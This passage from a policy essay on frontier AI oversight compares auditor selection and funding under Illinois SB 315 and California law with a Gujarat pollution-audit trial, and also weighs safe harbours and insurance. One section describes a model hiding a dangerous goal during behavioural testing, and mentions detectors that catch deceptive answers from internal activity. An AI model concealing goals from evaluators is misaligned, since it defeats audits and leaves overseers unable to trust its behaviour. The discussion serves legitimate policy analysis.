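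### Who chooses and pays an AI auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which leaves audits optional, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

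| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, on paper |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers who repeated 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No dedicated body |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The state approves evaluators and registers auditors |
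| White House Accord | The company | The company | Nobody |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | The developer, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the developer | A new body that could withdraw accreditation |

SB 315 forbids a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have relevant expertise. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's old system limited how long an auditor could serve a plant, and dishonest auditors could lose their licence. SB 315 has neither rule, and it penalises only the developer for a missing or inadequate audit.

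SB 315 makes auditors more visible than they were in Gujarat. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, which must describe the auditor's methods and bear the lead auditor's signature. That gives auditors a reputation to protect. However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a problem.

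Illinois could move closer to the audit system tested in the Gujarat trial without building a large new bureaucracy. SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Legislators could fund audits with a similar levy and have a state agency choose the auditor. If an audit cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and about 0.4% for one just above the $500 million threshold. The time safety staff spent on the audit would probably matter more to both developers than the money.

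Choosing auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where about 40 audit firms were available in a year. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and some of them have worked for the companies they would have to examine, so an agency might have to choose from two or three candidates. It could still pay a second team to repeat some of the work, which is the easiest part of the Gujarat trial to apply to AI.

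Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits, though they also propose stricter oversight of auditors.

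### What an auditor can verify

A second team can repeat a pollution measurement, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that some of the most important claims about AI safety can't be checked this way. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing can give the same answers as a model without one, so no number of behavioural tests can prove that the goal is absent. They judge that deeper access for outside assessors could partly solve this problem under the EU's AI Act, but that SB 53 presumes kinds of access that assessors don't currently have.

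The objection is stronger against some audits than others. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, even if they can't show that it lacks one. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its model weights and fixed known faults. SB 53 doesn't require a company to prove that its models have no hidden goals, so the objection doesn't defeat an audit of compliance with that law. The objection does mean that a clean audit report doesn't prove a model is safe.

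Better access to AI models could make rules harder to avoid. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that the methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the question.

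Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four levels so that readers know how much confidence each audit deserves. The first level matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

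### Protecting companies that promise more

Audits will catch more broken promises, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep promises vague. A safe harbour, which protects a company from a penalty if it meets certain conditions, could weaken that reason. Suppose the law required ten tests and a developer promised twenty. If the developer completed nineteen, including the required ten, and promptly disclosed that it had missed one, the safe harbour would protect it from a penalty. Its lawyers would then have less reason to cut the promise to ten.

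A safe harbour would save careful companies money, but it needs a clear legal minimum, which SB 53 and SB 315 lack. If legislators added one to either law as it stands, it might protect whatever a company had chosen to write, however weak. They would have to set at least a few common requirements first.

Protecting companies from lawsuits over actual harm is riskier. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That would have rewarded companies for seeking certification, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. SB 315, by contrast, leaves a company's duties under other laws intact.

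Exempting companies from inspections can reward good safety practice, but officials have to be willing to withdraw the exemption. The American workplace safety agency exempts sites with good safety programmes from routine inspections. In 2009 the GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the agency for letting some sites stay in the scheme after fatal accidents.

Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protection through safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. This could reassure companies that fear lawsuits over hacking tests, but it shouldn't excuse them from containing the tests properly.

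### Insurers as inspectors

Unlike auditors, insurers pay if something goes wrong, which gives them an additional reason to inspect the companies they cover. They can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.

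Insurance can help most when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $200 billion in damage can lose only a quarter of that, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it as careful as it should be. An insurer that covers more of the loss has a stronger reason to demand safeguards. The case for insurance is strongest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers then have less reason to punish the company beforehand.

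Insurers have a mixed record on improving safety in other industries. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that an ordinary insurance market wouldn't make frontier AI much safer. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He would ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

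This arrangement would stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer. In a mutual, they would also share the cost of one another's disasters, which would give careful companies a reason to insist on checks at careless ones. But careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless the premiums reflected each developer's risk. No insurer has the data on AI catastrophes to calculate such premiums, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer could pay.

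### Stricter rules and the reward for avoiding them

Each of these repairs could fail if it makes complying with the law much more expensive than avoiding it. In the earlier calculation, a careless company complied because complying cost 8 and avoiding the law cost 10. If legislators added requirements that raised the cost of complying to 14 and changed nothing else, the company would avoid the law and return to its old level of safety, leaving the public less safe than under the milder law.

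Some repairs are therefore safer for legislators to adopt first than others. Rechecking auditors' work and counting a developer's smaller models make avoidance harder while adding little to the cost of honest compliance. A power to block dangerous releases, which Amodei and OpenAI want, greatly increases what a company can gain by understating how much computation it uses or what a model can do. If officials had that power before they could check such claims, it would mainly restrict the companies that reported honestly.
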